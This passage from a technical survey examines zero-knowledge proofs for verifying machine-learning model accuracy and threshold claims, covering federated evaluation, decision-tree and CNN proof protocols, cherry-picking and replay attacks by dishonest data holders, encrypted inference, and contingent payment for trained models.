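In the protocol description, the circuit checks that the weights match the published hash, runs the model, calculates the mean loss and compares it with the limit. The paper's limitations section, however, says that the current circuit checks only the threshold condition and leaves out both the run of the model and the loss calculation. The client does those steps in ordinary software and enters the result as a secret number. The two versions prove very different statements:

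- **As designed:** the client knows weights W and records D such that W matches the published hash and L(W, D) < T.
- **As built:** the client knows a number L such that L < T.

As the statement is built, anyone can prove it by entering a low enough number, whatever the real loss is. So the proof gives the company no better evidence than a message from the hospital saying "we passed".

Soundness guarantees only that the number the client enters is below the limit, not that the number came from the model. The paper's security analysis nevertheless states that malicious clients cannot falsely claim a loss below the limit. That guarantee requires the full circuit, which the paper describes but does not implement.

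### What the timings measure

The client's time covers an ordinary run of the model plus the proof of the comparison. The MNIST times fit this well. Going from 5 clients to 20 cuts each client's data to a quarter, but the time falls only from 0.49 to 0.41 seconds. All three times match a fixed time of about 0.38 seconds plus a small part that shrinks with the amount of data. If the circuit ran the model on every record, nearly all of the time would shrink with the data.

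The average proof size and checking time for the activity dataset are about a third of those for MNIST, which looks like an artefact of averaging. A Groth16 proof has the same size whatever the model, and the prototype needs only a comparison for either dataset, so the proofs should be equally large and equally quick to check. But about a third of the activity clients passed, and counting clients that sent no proof as zero would produce the lower averages. A third of 0.79 KiB is 0.26 KiB, and a third of 0.31 seconds is 0.10 seconds.

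This is an inference, and it conflicts with the paper's wording. Commey and colleagues describe these sizes and checking times as averages for valid proofs and attribute the shorter client time to a simpler model. The client times are slightly less than a third of the MNIST times, so the model may account for some of the difference. But if the averages do include zeros, a proof for the activity data takes about as long as one for MNIST, and the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the MNIST model takes three to four times as long.

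### The cost of running the model inside the proof

Taherpour and Wang (2026), in *ZK-HybridFL*, describe a circuit that does include the model and the loss calculation. Their network has no central server. Each participant trains its own version of the model, tests it on a private batch of records and publishes the exact loss with a proof. This is a proved score, but turning it into a threshold proof would require only one more comparison. They timed proofs for batches of ten records on a 16-core processor:

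| Network | Weights | Arithmetic operations per record | Time to prove ten records | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected | 3,600 | 3,500 | 3.2 s | 0.16 GB |
| Small convolutional | 19,800 | 68,000 | 32 s | 4.2 GB |
| Recurrent, for text | 29,000 | 950,000 | 360 s | 4.3 GB |
| MobileNetV2, for images | 1.3 million | 300 million | 665 s | 31 GB |

A high-end graphics processor cut the time to 44 seconds for the recurrent network and 76 seconds for MobileNetV2. Checking a proof took at most 0.11 seconds.

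These figures are only a rough guide. Taherpour and Wang say that proving time grows roughly in line with the number of operations, but the recurrent network took more than half as long as MobileNetV2 despite needing only about one three-hundredth as many operations. They also say they used Groth16, but their proofs are 17 to 118 KB, far larger than Groth16 proofs. The measurements probably come from a PLONK-style system, which ezkl, one of the tools they list, uses.

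These times are still far longer than ZKP-FedEval's. If 20 clients split MNIST's 10,000 test images equally, each has 500. At the small convolutional network's 3.2 seconds per image, proving 500 images would take about 27 minutes, whereas Commey and colleagues measured 0.41 seconds. Their own MNIST network would take longer. The paper describes it in two different ways, and even the smaller version requires about 2.8 million multiplications per image.

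In *SoK: Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026) review 13 systems for verifiable training and aggregation. They report that VerifBFL, which proves that a client's model reaches a stated accuracy, took about 82 seconds to prove this for an MNIST network, after a one-time setup of 13 minutes.

A hospital that tests a model once a month could run a 27-minute proof overnight, but the delay matters more in a network that trains continuously. Taherpour and Wang let participants keep training while their proofs run and allow two training rounds before a missing proof has consequences. Their MNIST rounds last 24 to 30 seconds, so an 11-minute MobileNetV2 proof on an ordinary processor would miss that deadline by about ten minutes.

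Another option is to repeat some of the calculations instead of proving them all. In *OPFL* (2026), clients commit to their private inputs, and a committee audits a client's training step by replaying it and comparing the results. The same approach could work for evaluation, where repeating 500 predictions takes very little time. But the committee would need access to the patients' records or a protected way to compute on them.

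### Old proofs and borrowed proofs

The nonce prevents replay, in which a client sends an old proof again. Suppose a hospital passes in March with a loss of 0.48. In April the company tests the same model against the same limit, but the hospital has new patients and its loss is now 0.7. Without a nonce, both tests would have the same public inputs, so the March proof would pass again. The company rejects that proof when it checks it against April's nonce. Changing the model also changes the hash, so the nonce matters most when the server tests the same model more than once. It adds little protection in the prototype, where a dishonest client can make a new false proof each month.

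The nonce doesn't show who made a proof. Every client in a round has the same public inputs, so a hospital that missed the limit could send a copy of another hospital's proof. Rejecting exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because anyone can re-randomise a Groth16 proof into a different valid proof of the same statement.

Adding the client's identity to the public inputs would stop this copying. Rizzini and colleagues propose a framework in which the public statement for a client's training step includes the round, the client's index and a reference to its dataset, such as a commitment. Only one of the 13 systems they reviewed ties its evidence to the round in this way, and only two tie it to a dataset, although they rate both as easy to implement. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) ties its proofs to authenticated client submissions and to the session and round,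 but those proofs are about how model updates are combined.

Identity checks leave two ways to cheat. One organisation could register as ten clients and be counted ten times, a problem that none of the 13 systems fully solves. A neighbouring hospital could also help a failing one by making a new proof in its name, using data from its own patients, whose cases are easier for the model. To prevent this, the statement being proved must specify whose data the client used.

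### Choosing the easy patients

Even if the circuit ran the whole model, a client could still choose its test records, because ZKP-FedEval's public inputs contain no commitment to the data. The five patients in the earlier example have a mean loss of 0.561, so the hospital fails at a limit of 0.5. It could pass with correct calculations by leaving out the fifth patient, which lowers the mean to 0.299. It could also test only the first patient and get 0.105, since the public inputs don't include the number of records.

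Taherpour and Wang call this attack "Private-Test Cherry Pick". Participants in their network have a reason to try it, because a lower loss earns a larger reward and makes others more likely to build on their model. Each participant commits to its test batch only after training the model, so it can look for records on which the model does well, or invent some, and commit to those.

The defence is a small public test set of about 400 examples. Anyone can run a participant's model on it and file a challenge if the resulting loss differs from the published loss by more than 0.01. A committee then votes on the challenge, and a participant caught cheating is supposed to lose part of its deposit.

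That tolerance is too tight for small batches. The five patients' losses have a standard deviation of about 0.6. If that is typical, the mean loss of ten honestly chosen records varies by about 0.19 from batch to batch, so most honest participants would fall outside the band. Reducing the variation to 0.01 would take about 3,700 records. Even then, a hospital with unusually ill patients might fall outside the band.

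It is also unclear whether cheats lose their deposits. The security argument relies on this, but the main text says that the system penalises participants only for making false challenges, not for submitting invalid work. The defence also needs the exact loss, which a threshold proof keeps hidden. A company could still require the model to pass on public examples too, but that wouldn't show whether the hospital had picked its own records fairly.

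### Committing first and sampling later

If the hospital commits to its whole test set before the server releases the model, it cannot choose records to suit that model. The commitment itself takes little time. For VPFL, an MNIST training system in the review by Rizzini and colleagues, tying a submission to a dataset took the client 26 milliseconds and the verifier 39. Checking the commitment inside a circuit takes longer, and running the model on every committed record takes much longer than that.

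To reduce that work, the verifier can choose a random sample after the client has committed to its records. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) propose this for American banks in *ZK-SR117*, where a nonce from the bank's examiner determines which records the bank must use. If a hospital knew the nonce in advance, it could rearrange its records and commit again until the nonce selected records with low loss. A computer would quickly find such an arrangement even if only one in a thousand worked.

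Uddin and colleagues tested their circuits on 32,768 mortgage applications from 2022, split across 32 proofs. Proving the difference in approval rates between groups took less than 4 seconds per proof and about two minutes in total. Proving the calibration error took about 14.7 seconds per proof and nearly eight minutes in total. The demonstration used a fixed, published nonce, so a bank could have predicted the sample. They specify an unpredictable nonce and a proof that the bank sampled correctly, but leave both for future work.

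Sampling also can't correct a biased pool. A hospital that commits only to its healthier patients will pass with any sample drawn from them, and Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that a client choosing its own pool can cherry-pick at that earlier step. They propose sampling from records that the bank has already filed with its regulator. A hospital could use cases it has already reported to a disease registry, as long as it reported them before it had any reason to favour the model.

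### Records signed at the source

A client can commit to invented records as easily as to real ones, so preventing invention requires a different remedy. In *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (Lee, Heiss and colleagues, 2024), certified devices, such as medical monitors, sign their measurements. When a device joins the network, a proof shows that a recognised authority certified it, without revealing the device's public key. In each training round, the client's proof covers both the training and the devices' signatures, while keeping the measurements and signatures private.

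Lee and colleagues report that their system takes only marginally more work than an earlier one that proved the training alone. Their prototype was built for training, but an evaluation circuit could check the same signatures. The extra work would grow with the number of signatures, so it would be less if a device signed a whole day's readings at once instead of signing each reading.

A test record needs the correct diagnosis as well as the signed blood-pressure reading. The diagnosis usually comes from a doctor or a laboratory, and if they don't sign it too, the hospital can change it. Signatures also don't reveal which records the hospital left out. If each device numbered its readings before signing them, the circuit could check for gaps in the sequence, so the hospital couldn't drop a difficult case unnoticed.

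## A hidden model tested on data that everyone can see

So far, the hospital's records have been secret and the model has been shared. A company that sells a diagnostic model is usually willing to run a public benchmark but not to publish the weights. The vendor is now the prover, and a customer or regulator is the verifier. Because the test set can be a public input, the verifier knows exactly which records count, and the vendor can't drop the difficult ones. The vendor can still build a model around those records, because it has seen them too. The first accuracy proofs all used a hidden model and public test data.

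### Decision trees

In 2020, Jiaheng Zhang, Zhiyong Fang, Yupeng Zhang and Dawn Song published *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy*. Wang and Hoang (2022), in *ezDPS*, credit it with starting research on zero-knowledge machine learning. A decision tree classifies a case by comparing one attribute at a time with a cut-off, such as a patient's temperature with 38°C. Each comparison, made at an internal node, sends the case left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the diagnosis.

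The vendor commits to the tree from the bottom up. It hashes each leaf, then gives each internal node a hash of its attribute number, its cut-off and the hashes of its two children. The hash of the root, mixed with a random string, is the commitment. Changing any cut-off in the tree would change the commitment.

To prove one prediction, the vendor enters the nodes on the path from root to leaf as secret values, along with the hash of each branch that the case didn't take. The circuit recomputes the hashes up to the root and compares the result with the commitment. It also uses a range check at each node to verify that the case took the correct branch.

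The questions themselves are secret, which makes this harder than it sounds. A circuit that visibly read attribute 3 first would give away part of the tree, and one that searched every attribute at every node would be slow. Zhang and colleagues instead have the vendor supply a reordered copy of the record, with the attributes in the order that the path needs them. The circuit then has to show that the copy has the same entries as the original. Wang and Hoang, who reuse this check, write it as

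(v₁ − τ)(v₂ − τ)… = (v′₁ − τ)(v′₂ − τ)…

where v is the original, v′ is the copy and τ is a random number that the verifier picks after the vendor has fixed the copy. Reordering the entries doesn't change the product, while a false entry almost always does. With the entries 38, 61 and 120 and τ = 1, any order gives 37 × 60 × 119 = 264,180, but changing the 61 to 62 gives 268,583. Each entry also has to carry its attribute number, or the vendor could pass off an age as a temperature.

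To prove an accuracy claim, the circuit hashes the whole tree once and uses a product check similar to the one above to show that every node on every path comes from that tree. This avoids repeating the steps above for every case, which would require many more hashes, and hashes take a lot of computation inside a circuit. With 5,000 cases and a tree 23 levels deep, repeating the steps could take up to 115,000 hashes, most of them repeats because every path starts at the root. For a tree with 1,029 nodes, hashing the tree once cuts the number of hashes by a factor of up to about 110. The circuit then compares each prediction with the public label and adds up the matches.

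Zhang and colleagues report that generating a proof for that tree on 5,000 cases with 54 attributes each takes 250 seconds, or about 0.05 seconds per case. The proof is 287 KB and takes 15.8 seconds to check. Running the tree directly would be much faster than checking the proof, but the verifier doesn't have the tree.

Their definition of soundness requires that a cheating vendor have only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept an accuracy figure that differs from the committed tree's real accuracy on the dataset in question. It places no condition on the tree's accuracy on any other data.

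### The sumcheck protocol

Neural networks need a different approach, because nearly all of their computation is adding up products. *zkCNN*, which Liu and colleagues published a year later, uses the sumcheck protocol, a method from the early 1990s for checking a long sum without recomputing it.

Suppose a model has four secret weights, 1, 4, 3 and 6, and a test record has four public inputs, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The products are 2, 12, 9 and 24, and the vendor wants to prove that they add up to 47. It labels the four positions 00, 01, 10 and 11 and finds a formula for each list, where a is the first digit of the label and b is the second:

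W(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3b and X(a, b) = 2 + a + b

At 11, for example, these give 6 and 4. (Most lists also need an extra term in ab.) The formulas have values at other numbers too, and the verifier uses those to catch mistakes:

1. The vendor multiplies W by X, leaves a as an unknown z, and adds up the results for b = 0 and b = 1. It sends the polynomial q₁(z) = 14 + 15z + 4z². The verifier checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 14 + 33 = 47, picks a random number, say 5, and calculates q₁(5) = 189.
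2. The vendor now fixes a = 5, leaves b as the unknown and sends q₂(z) = 77 + 32z + 3z². The verifier checks that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = 77 + 112 = 189, picks another random number, say 10, and calculates q₂(10) = 697.
3. The verifier checks that W(5, 10) × X(5, 10) = 41 × 17 = 697. It can work out the 17 itself from the public inputs. For the 41, the vendor uses a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove the value of a committed polynomial at one point without revealing the rest.

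If the vendor claims a sum of 50 instead, it must send a false first polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 50, such as 14 + 18z + 4z². At 5, this polynomial gives 204 and the true one gives 189, so the vendor must now defend a new false claim. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a dishonest vendor working modulo 7,919 has at most a 2 in 7,919 chance of escaping detection in each round. With a 254-bit prime, the chance is negligible. Each extra round doubles the number of products in the sum, so 20 rounds cover more than a million.

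The example as it stands reveals a little about the weights. The 41 gives one equation in four unknowns, and four proofs at different points would usually reveal all four weights. Zero-knowledge versions hide such values by adding random masking polynomials. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes this masking in detail.

Checking a whole network takes a series of these exchanges, working backward through the layers. The verifier starts with a claim about the network's output, and a sumcheck turns it into a claim about the previous layer's values at random points. Another sumcheck does the same for the layer before that, and so on until the remaining claims concern only the inputs, the weights and some helper values, such as the bits that show whether a ReLU's input was negative. The vendor has to commit to the weights and the helper values, but not to every intermediate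 result.

### Convolutions

Image models spend most of their time on convolutions, in which a small grid of weights slides across an image and produces one sum of products at each position. In one dimension, sliding the weights (5, 4) along the pixels (1, 2, 3) gives 1×5 + 2×4 = 13 and 2×5 + 3×4 = 22. The same numbers appear when two polynomials are multiplied, with the weights in reverse order:

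(1 + 2t + 3t²)(4 + 5t) = 4 + 13t + 22t² + 15t³

The fast Fourier transform (FFT) is a standard way to speed up such multiplications. It converts each list of coefficients into a list of values, multiplies the values pair by pair, and converts back. Liu and colleagues devised a sumcheck for the conversions in which the prover's extra work grows in proportion to the length of the list. The work of the standard FFT grows faster than that, so for long lists, proving the result adds less work than computing it.

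The zkCNN paper tested its method on VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers and, in this version, 15 million weights. Proving one prediction took 88.3 seconds, and the 341 KB proof took 59.3 milliseconds to check. For LeNet-5, a much smaller network, the paper reports proofs 213 times faster than those of ZEN, a compiler from earlier in 2021 by Boyuan Feng, Lianke Qin and colleagues. Like zkCNN, ZEN handled both predictions and accuracy. It converted networks into Groth16-style constraints and saved work by packing several small numbers into one large one, but still had to express the network's multiplications as constraints. The zkCNN paper also estimates that its method is 1,264 times faster than a system called vCNN.

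The accuracy proof for VGG16 covered 20 images, so the score could move only in steps of five percentage points. Proving 20 predictions separately would take about half an hour. Luck and colleagues point out that the paper's formal security definition covers individual predictions but not accuracy, and they found the same omission in ezDPS. A proof that covers each prediction and the count of correct ones still gives a guarantee for the public test set, but the reader has to work out exactly what that guarantee is.

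### From an exchange to a single message

A sumcheck transcript convinces only the verifier who took part, because the vendor and a friendly verifier could have agreed on the random numbers beforehand. The Fiat–Shamir transform, from 1986, turns the exchange into a single message by replacing the verifier's random numbers with hashes. In the example, the vendor would get its first number by hashing the commitment to the weights, the public inputs, the claimed sum and q₁, and its second by adding q₂ to that list and hashing again. Anyone can recompute both numbers. The transform works because the verifier sends only random numbers.

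The hash has to cover the whole statement. If it left out the commitment to the weights, the vendor could make up both polynomials, see which numbers the hash produced, and then choose weights that pass the final check. The prime must also be large, because the vendor can now test attempts in private. Modulo 7,919, it could keep adjusting a false polynomial until the hash landed on one of the two points where it matches the true one, which would take about 4,000 tries. *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, showed that even a standard layer-by-layer protocol of this type can accept a false result after the transform if the cheat designs the circuit and builds the hash function into it. A verifier therefore needs to inspect the circuit as well as the proof.

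### Attestations for many kinds of model

Zhang and colleagues built their protocol for decision trees, and Liu and colleagues built theirs for convolutional networks. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, aimed for a system that could handle almost any model. It takes a trained model in ONNX, a common file format, and turns it into a circuit with ezkl, a program that several of them helped to develop. It then produces one proof per test case. Each proof shows the input, the output and a hash of the weights, so a verifier can confirm that the same model produced all the outputs.

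The vendor can package these proofs in three ways:

- **A bundle of separate proofs.** Anyone can check them, compare the outputs with the public labels and calculate the accuracy. They can also calculate anything else the data allow, such as accuracy by sex or skin colour for a face recognition model. The drawback for the vendor is that a competitor could train a copycat on the published outputs.
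- **One combined proof that still lists the outputs.** It is convenient on a blockchain, but it takes extra work to make and exposes just as much.
- **One combined proof that shows only the result.** A purpose-built circuit checks the individual proofs, compares the hidden outputs with the labels and reveals the accuracy or another chosen measure. Someone has to write this circuit for each type of score, and someone else should audit it, since a mistake in the scoring code would produce a valid proof of the wrong number.

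Only the last of these proves the score without exposing the outputs, but it also prevents the public from looking for problems the vendor didn't choose to measure. A high overall accuracy can hide poor results for one group, so a customer who cares about fairness should ask for scores by group before the vendor builds the circuit.

South and colleagues timed one proof for each of eight models, six of which appear below. The last column shows how long 10,000 proofs would take if the vendor made them one after another.

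| Model | Weights | Time per proof | Proving key | Time for 10,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 715 KB | 17 minutes |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 276 MB | 8 hours |
| Small fully connected network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB | 50 minutes |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB | 8.6 hours |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB | 4 days |
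| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB | 322 days |

The language model needs one proof for every token, or word fragment, that it writes. The vendor can run the model first and prove the tokens in parallel, but each machine would need room for the 219 GB key. South and colleagues found this key to be the main limit on model size. Proving time also rises in jumps, because the system rounds the number of constraints up to the next power of two. A model with just over a power of two constraints can therefore take twice as long to prove as one with just under.

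Checking takes 0.02 seconds for the fully connected network. The paper gives the size of the whole bundle for that network and the handwritten digits of MNIST as under 100 MB, but at 21 KB per proof, 10,000 test images would come to about 210 MB before compression.

These figures also help to explain the timings that Taherpour and Wang published for their federated network. Three of their models have the same numbers of weights and operations as three of the models here, and their times for ten records are ten to eleven times as long as the times here for one record. This fits the guess that Taherpour and Wang used ezkl, and it suggests that batching ten records saved no time.

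To catch vendors that switch models after the test, South and colleagues suggest that a vendor answer queries immediately and prove that an answer came from the tested model only when a customer challenges it. If a vendor secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of queries, 100 random challenges would miss this about 0.6% of the time. The vendor has to keep enough information about each query to prove its answer later, and the vendor and customer have to allow for small differences between the ordinary model and its quantised version.

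### How much faster the proofs have become

The speeds of all three systems are now mainly of historical interest. VGG16 is the easiest model to use for comparison, since researchers have kept using it. Qu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove a VGG16 prediction in 12.6 seconds, 6.7 times faster than zkCNN. Image models apply many filters to many versions of the image at once, and the new protocol proves all of these convolutions with an amount of work that matches the size of their inputs and outputs. Proving a prediction this way takes about ten times as long as running the model on an ordinary processor, whereas general-purpose systems typically take more than a thousand times as long.

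Sanjaya and colleagues reran zkCNN on a machine with 192 cores. It took 67.0 seconds, because a single large proof can't keep that many cores busy. Their system instead cuts the network into sections, commits to the values that pass from one section to the next, and proves the sections in parallel. Neighbouring proofs use the same commitment, so the vendor can't change the values in between. With five sections, the time fell to 20.6 seconds. The proof grew from 345 KB to 1,046 KB and memory use rose from 9.6 GB to 17.1 GB, but neither increase matters much on a machine of that size.

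Proving 10,000 test images one at a time would take ten days at 88.3 seconds each, or 35 hours at 12.6 seconds each. A vendor could plausibly spend the shorter time on an annual certification. But the two figures come from different machines, so the ratio between them, a gain of only 6.7 times in four years, is a better guide to progress than the raw times.

General-purpose tools have been slower. *Bionetta*, which presents a rival system and bases its comparison partly on estimates, lists times of 535 seconds for ezkl and 1.05 seconds for zkCNN on a LeNet-5 network. South and colleagues wanted flexibility, and their 2024 system was far more general than zkCNN but probably much slower on the networks that both could handle. *ZKTorch* (2025) narrows the gap. It supports 61 common types of layer, produces proofs less than a third the size of zkCNN's, and merges partial proofs in parallel, which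 makes proving up to six times faster.

### Turning a score into a pass

Each of these systems can prove a model's exact score, and a small change lets it prove only that the model passed. The vendor makes the number of correct answers a secret value, and the circuit checks that this number minus the required minimum isn't negative.

Suppose the customer requires the decision tree to reach 95% accuracy on the 5,000 test cases, or 4,750 correct answers. The circuit applies the range check from the five-patient example to the secret count minus 4,750. The difference can't exceed 250, so eight bits are enough. A vendor with 4,810 correct answers would use the binary digits of 60, and the customer would learn only that the total lies between 4,750 and 5,000. The nine extra constraints add no noticeable time to a proof that takes 250 seconds.

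zkCNN needs slightly more rearrangement, because the layer-by-layer protocol begins with the prover sending the output openly. If the count is the output, the verifier sees it. The vendor can instead add a final layer that calculates b × (b − 1) for each secret bit b, and also subtracts the number that the bits spell out from the count minus the minimum. With 17 of 20 images correct and a minimum of 16, the difference is 1, which fits in three bits. The new output is a row of zeros for any passing score, and the count becomes one more hidden intermediate value. The bits join the helper values that the vendor commits to at the start.

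A vendor can turn the attestations by South and colleagues into threshold proofs by changing the combined proof, which shows only the result. The changed circuit keeps the accuracy secret and outputs a pass. This doesn't work for a bundle of separate proofs, because each one shows its output and anyone can count the correct ones. For the same reason, the vendor would also have to keep the individual proofs private.

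ezDPS already works with a limit. It covers an older style of model, in which a wavelet transform cleans up the data, principal component analysis picks out the main features and a support vector machine classifies them. Luck and colleagues describe its accuracy proof as showing that the score is above a stated threshold on a public dataset. Its toolkit includes the same check on binary digits.

Fairness limits need more care. Suppose a public test set has 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, and the model is right for 540 (90%) and 348 (87%) of them. The customer wants the accuracy gap to be below five percentage points. Multiplying through by 600 × 400 removes the fractions, so the circuit has to check that 540 × 400 − 348 × 600 = 7,200 lies between −12,000 and 12,000. This takes two comparisons, one for each bound.

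The circuit must also count every correct answer, because a vendor could leave some out to meet a limit on the gap. If the model were right for 90% of group A and 75% of group B, the vendor could omit 90 of group A's 540 correct answers and falsely "prove" that the model is right for 75% of both groups. To prevent this, the circuit needs the same constraints as an exact accuracy score, which force a flag to 1 whenever the model is right.

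## Test data that belong to someone else: outside testers and paying buyers

A vendor that has seen the test set can train on it, so a careful customer prefers records the vendor has never seen. That splits the witness between the vendor, who has the model, and the outsider, who has the records. To get around this, the vendor can compute on data it can't read, or the outsider can hand over the data once the vendor can no longer change the model.

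### Computing on encrypted images

Weng, Weng and colleagues (2022) take the first route in *pvCNN*. They envision a marketplace where vendors advertise image models and outside testers contribute images. Customers, who may arrive months later, should be able to rely on the advertised accuracy without contacting anyone.

Their main tool is homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, the key is 1,001, and a tester encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of the key. A pixel value of 3 might become 3 + 7 × 1,001 = 7,010, and a value of 4 might become 4 + 2 × 1,001 = 2,006. A vendor with secret weights 5 and 2 calculates 5 × 7,010 + 2 × 2,006 = 39,062. The tester divides this by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, 23, which is 5 × 3 + 2 × 4. This toy version is easy to break. Real schemes also add small random errors,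 which grow with every multiplication and limit how many can be done in a row.

According to Weng and colleagues, running a whole network this way is about 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than running it on ordinary data, and proving all of it would be unaffordable. They therefore cut the network in two:

1. Each tester commits to its images and uploads encrypted copies, with the correct labels unencrypted.
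2. The vendor commits to both parts of the network. It keeps the first part and gives the second to a server.
3. The vendor runs the first part on the encrypted images and proves that it used the committed weights and images.
4. A re-encryption step converts the results so that the server can decrypt them. The server runs the second part on the decrypted values.
5. The server proves its own part and publishes the share of correct predictions.

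A linking proof shows that the server started from the same numbers that the vendor finished with. When many testers test the same model, the platform combines their proofs into one. A committee of the platform's computers checks the combined proof and posts the verdict by majority vote, so a customer who only reads the verdict has to trust most of the committee.

The proof shows the model's score, rather than only that the score meets a threshold, because the predicted and true labels are both public inputs and anyone can count the matches.

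The encrypted part can't use ReLU, since ReLU isn't made of additions and multiplications. The design replaces it with y² + y, a very different function that gives 6 for an input of −3, where ReLU gives 0. The vendor has to train and sell the network with the polynomial in it, because the score doesn't apply to a ReLU version.

### One constraint for a whole matrix product

Multiplying two 200 × 200 matrices takes 8 million multiplications, and a straightforward Groth16 circuit needs a constraint for each. Weng and colleagues changed Groth16 so that a single value in the circuit can be a whole matrix, and one constraint covers the entire product. To check that Y = W × X, the proof system tests whether

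tr(Zᵀ·W·X) = tr(Zᵀ·Y)

for a random matrix Z. The right-hand side is the sum of all the entries of Y, each multiplied by the matching entry of Z, and the left-hand side is the same sum for the true product. A wrong entry in Y almost always makes the two differ.

On 200 × 200 matrices of random whole numbers from 0 to 10, this made proving 13.9 times faster and setup 17.6 times faster than with ordinary Groth16. The setup data shrank from 769 MB to 3.7 MB. But the comparison covers only matrix multiplication, and ordinary Groth16 was already a weak baseline, because zkCNN had stopped writing convolutions as individual constraints a year earlier.

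The method's proofs are large and slow to check. For one convolutional layer applied to 1,000 MNIST images, the paper lists a proof of 351 MB and a checking time of 54,559 seconds, or about 15 hours. The matrices in that test have 3,360 rows and columns, or 11.3 million entries, and the proof takes up roughly 32 bytes per entry. An ordinary Groth16 proof has only three group elements. Few customers would check such a large proof themselves, so they would rely heavily on the committee.

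The encrypted run is slow too. On LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network, running the first part on one encrypted image took 13 seconds and 5 MB of storage when the cut came after the first convolution, and 54 seconds and 1.7 GB when it came after the first fully connected layer. In a separate test with the cut just after that layer's activation function, 100 images took 12,687 seconds, or about 127 seconds each, more than twice as long per image. At that rate, 10,000 images would take nearly 15 days, not including the proof.

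### What the server sees

The vendor never sees the testers' images, but its server receives the output of the first part of the network. Values from the early layers can still resemble the image, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct the original from them. Cutting the network at a later layer hides more but takes the extra time and storage just described. The vendor also protects the images with a form of adversarial training, in which it adjusts the network's weights until a simulated attacker does badly at reconstructing them.

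This is much weaker protection than encryption. A better attacker than the simulated one might still succeed, and the method doesn't limit how much it could recover. The paper's privacy theorem assumes that the vendor splits the network optimally, and its experiments measure time and storage rather than how well anyone can reconstruct the images.

The vendor also seems like the wrong party to put in charge of the defence. The images belong to the testers, who can't inspect the hidden first part. A vendor working with the server could commit to a first layer that passes each image through almost unchanged. Every proof would be valid, and the server would receive slightly blurred copies of the images. Weng and colleagues do allow for a server that colludes with the vendor to fake proofs, but their privacy guarantee covers only attackers who don't know the weights of the first part. (Secure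 hardware is another way to hide both sides.)

The unencrypted labels cause a smaller problem, because in the order above the vendor can see them before it commits to a model. If 80% of a tester's images are labelled "healthy", the vendor knows that a model that always answers "healthy" will score 80%. The testers are volunteers, so a friend of the vendor could also contribute easy images. The paper addresses this second problem by having many testers.

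*PrivaDE* (2025) also splits the model, but for a data market, where a model builder wants to know how useful a seller's records are before buying them. To keep the running time practical, it first distils the model into a smaller model that imitates it, and it uses cut-and-choose proofs, which check a random part of the work instead of all of it.

### Paying for a model that works

The outsider may want to buy the model. A seller who sends it first risks not getting paid, and a buyer who pays first risks getting a bad model or none at all.

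*Trustless Machine Learning Contracts* (Kurtulmus and Daniel, 2018) describes a scheme that needs no zero-knowledge proof, because the data and models are made public and anyone can repeat the calculation. The buyer deposits a reward in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and pay out money, and commits to its dataset in small groups of records. The contract picks 80% of the groups at random as training data, and the buyer publishes those. Sellers then submit trained models. When submissions close, the buyer publishes the remaining groups, the contract runs the models on them, and the best model that meets the buyer's criteria wins the reward.

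The random split stops the buyer from choosing a test set on which every model fails. A buyer who managed that would keep the reward and still get the weights, which become public as soon as a seller submits them. The randomness comes from recent blocks on the blockchain, and the buyer has five blocks, about a minute, to choose when to make the draw. With 20 groups there are 4,845 possible splits, so Kurtulmus and Daniel put the chance of getting one particular split at 5 in 4,845, or 0.1%. This somewhat understates the risk, because a buyer who would accept any of 100 favourable splits has a chance of about 10%.

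If the buyer never publishes the test data, the contract scores the models on the training data instead. Sellers still get paid, but the reward may go to whichever model memorised the most. Kurtulmus and Daniel also calculated that writing the MNIST dataset to the Ethereum blockchain would cost about $302,500 at January 2018 prices. They suggest homomorphic encryption as a future way to hide the data and the weights.

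### Contingent payment

Zero-knowledge contingent payment keeps the goods secret until the buyer has paid. Bitcoin Core (2016) announced the first such sale, of the solution to a Sudoku puzzle. The proof took about 20 seconds to make on a laptop and a few milliseconds to check. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *SmartZKCP*, explain how these exchanges work. Applied to a model, the steps are:

1. The seller encrypts the weights W with a key k, and sends the buyer the encrypted file E and the hash h = H(k).
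2. The seller sends a zero-knowledge proof that the file contains a good enough model.
3. The buyer checks the proof and locks the payment on a blockchain. The seller can collect it only by publishing a key whose hash is h before a deadline.
4. The seller publishes k and receives the money, and the buyer decrypts the file.

If the seller misses the deadline, the buyer gets the money back. With test data D and a required accuracy T, the proof has to cover three conditions:

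- Decrypt(k, E) = W
- H(k) = h
- the accuracy of W on D is at least T

Without the first condition, the seller could prove the accuracy of one model and deliver another. Without the second, the published key might not open the file. The third is an ordinary threshold proof, so a buyer who asked for 95% learns only that the model's accuracy is at least 95%. The buyer can measure the exact figure after paying.

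Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Zero Knowledge Contingent Payments for Trained Neural Networks*, extended the method to models that an expert trains for a buyer. They built it with zk-SNARKs and with Libra, a proof system based on sumcheck. In both systems the prover needs the whole witness and all the public inputs, so if the test data are unencrypted, the seller must see them before it can make the proof. The buyer should therefore reveal the test data only after it has E and h, which together fix the weights because the seller can't find a second key with the same hash.

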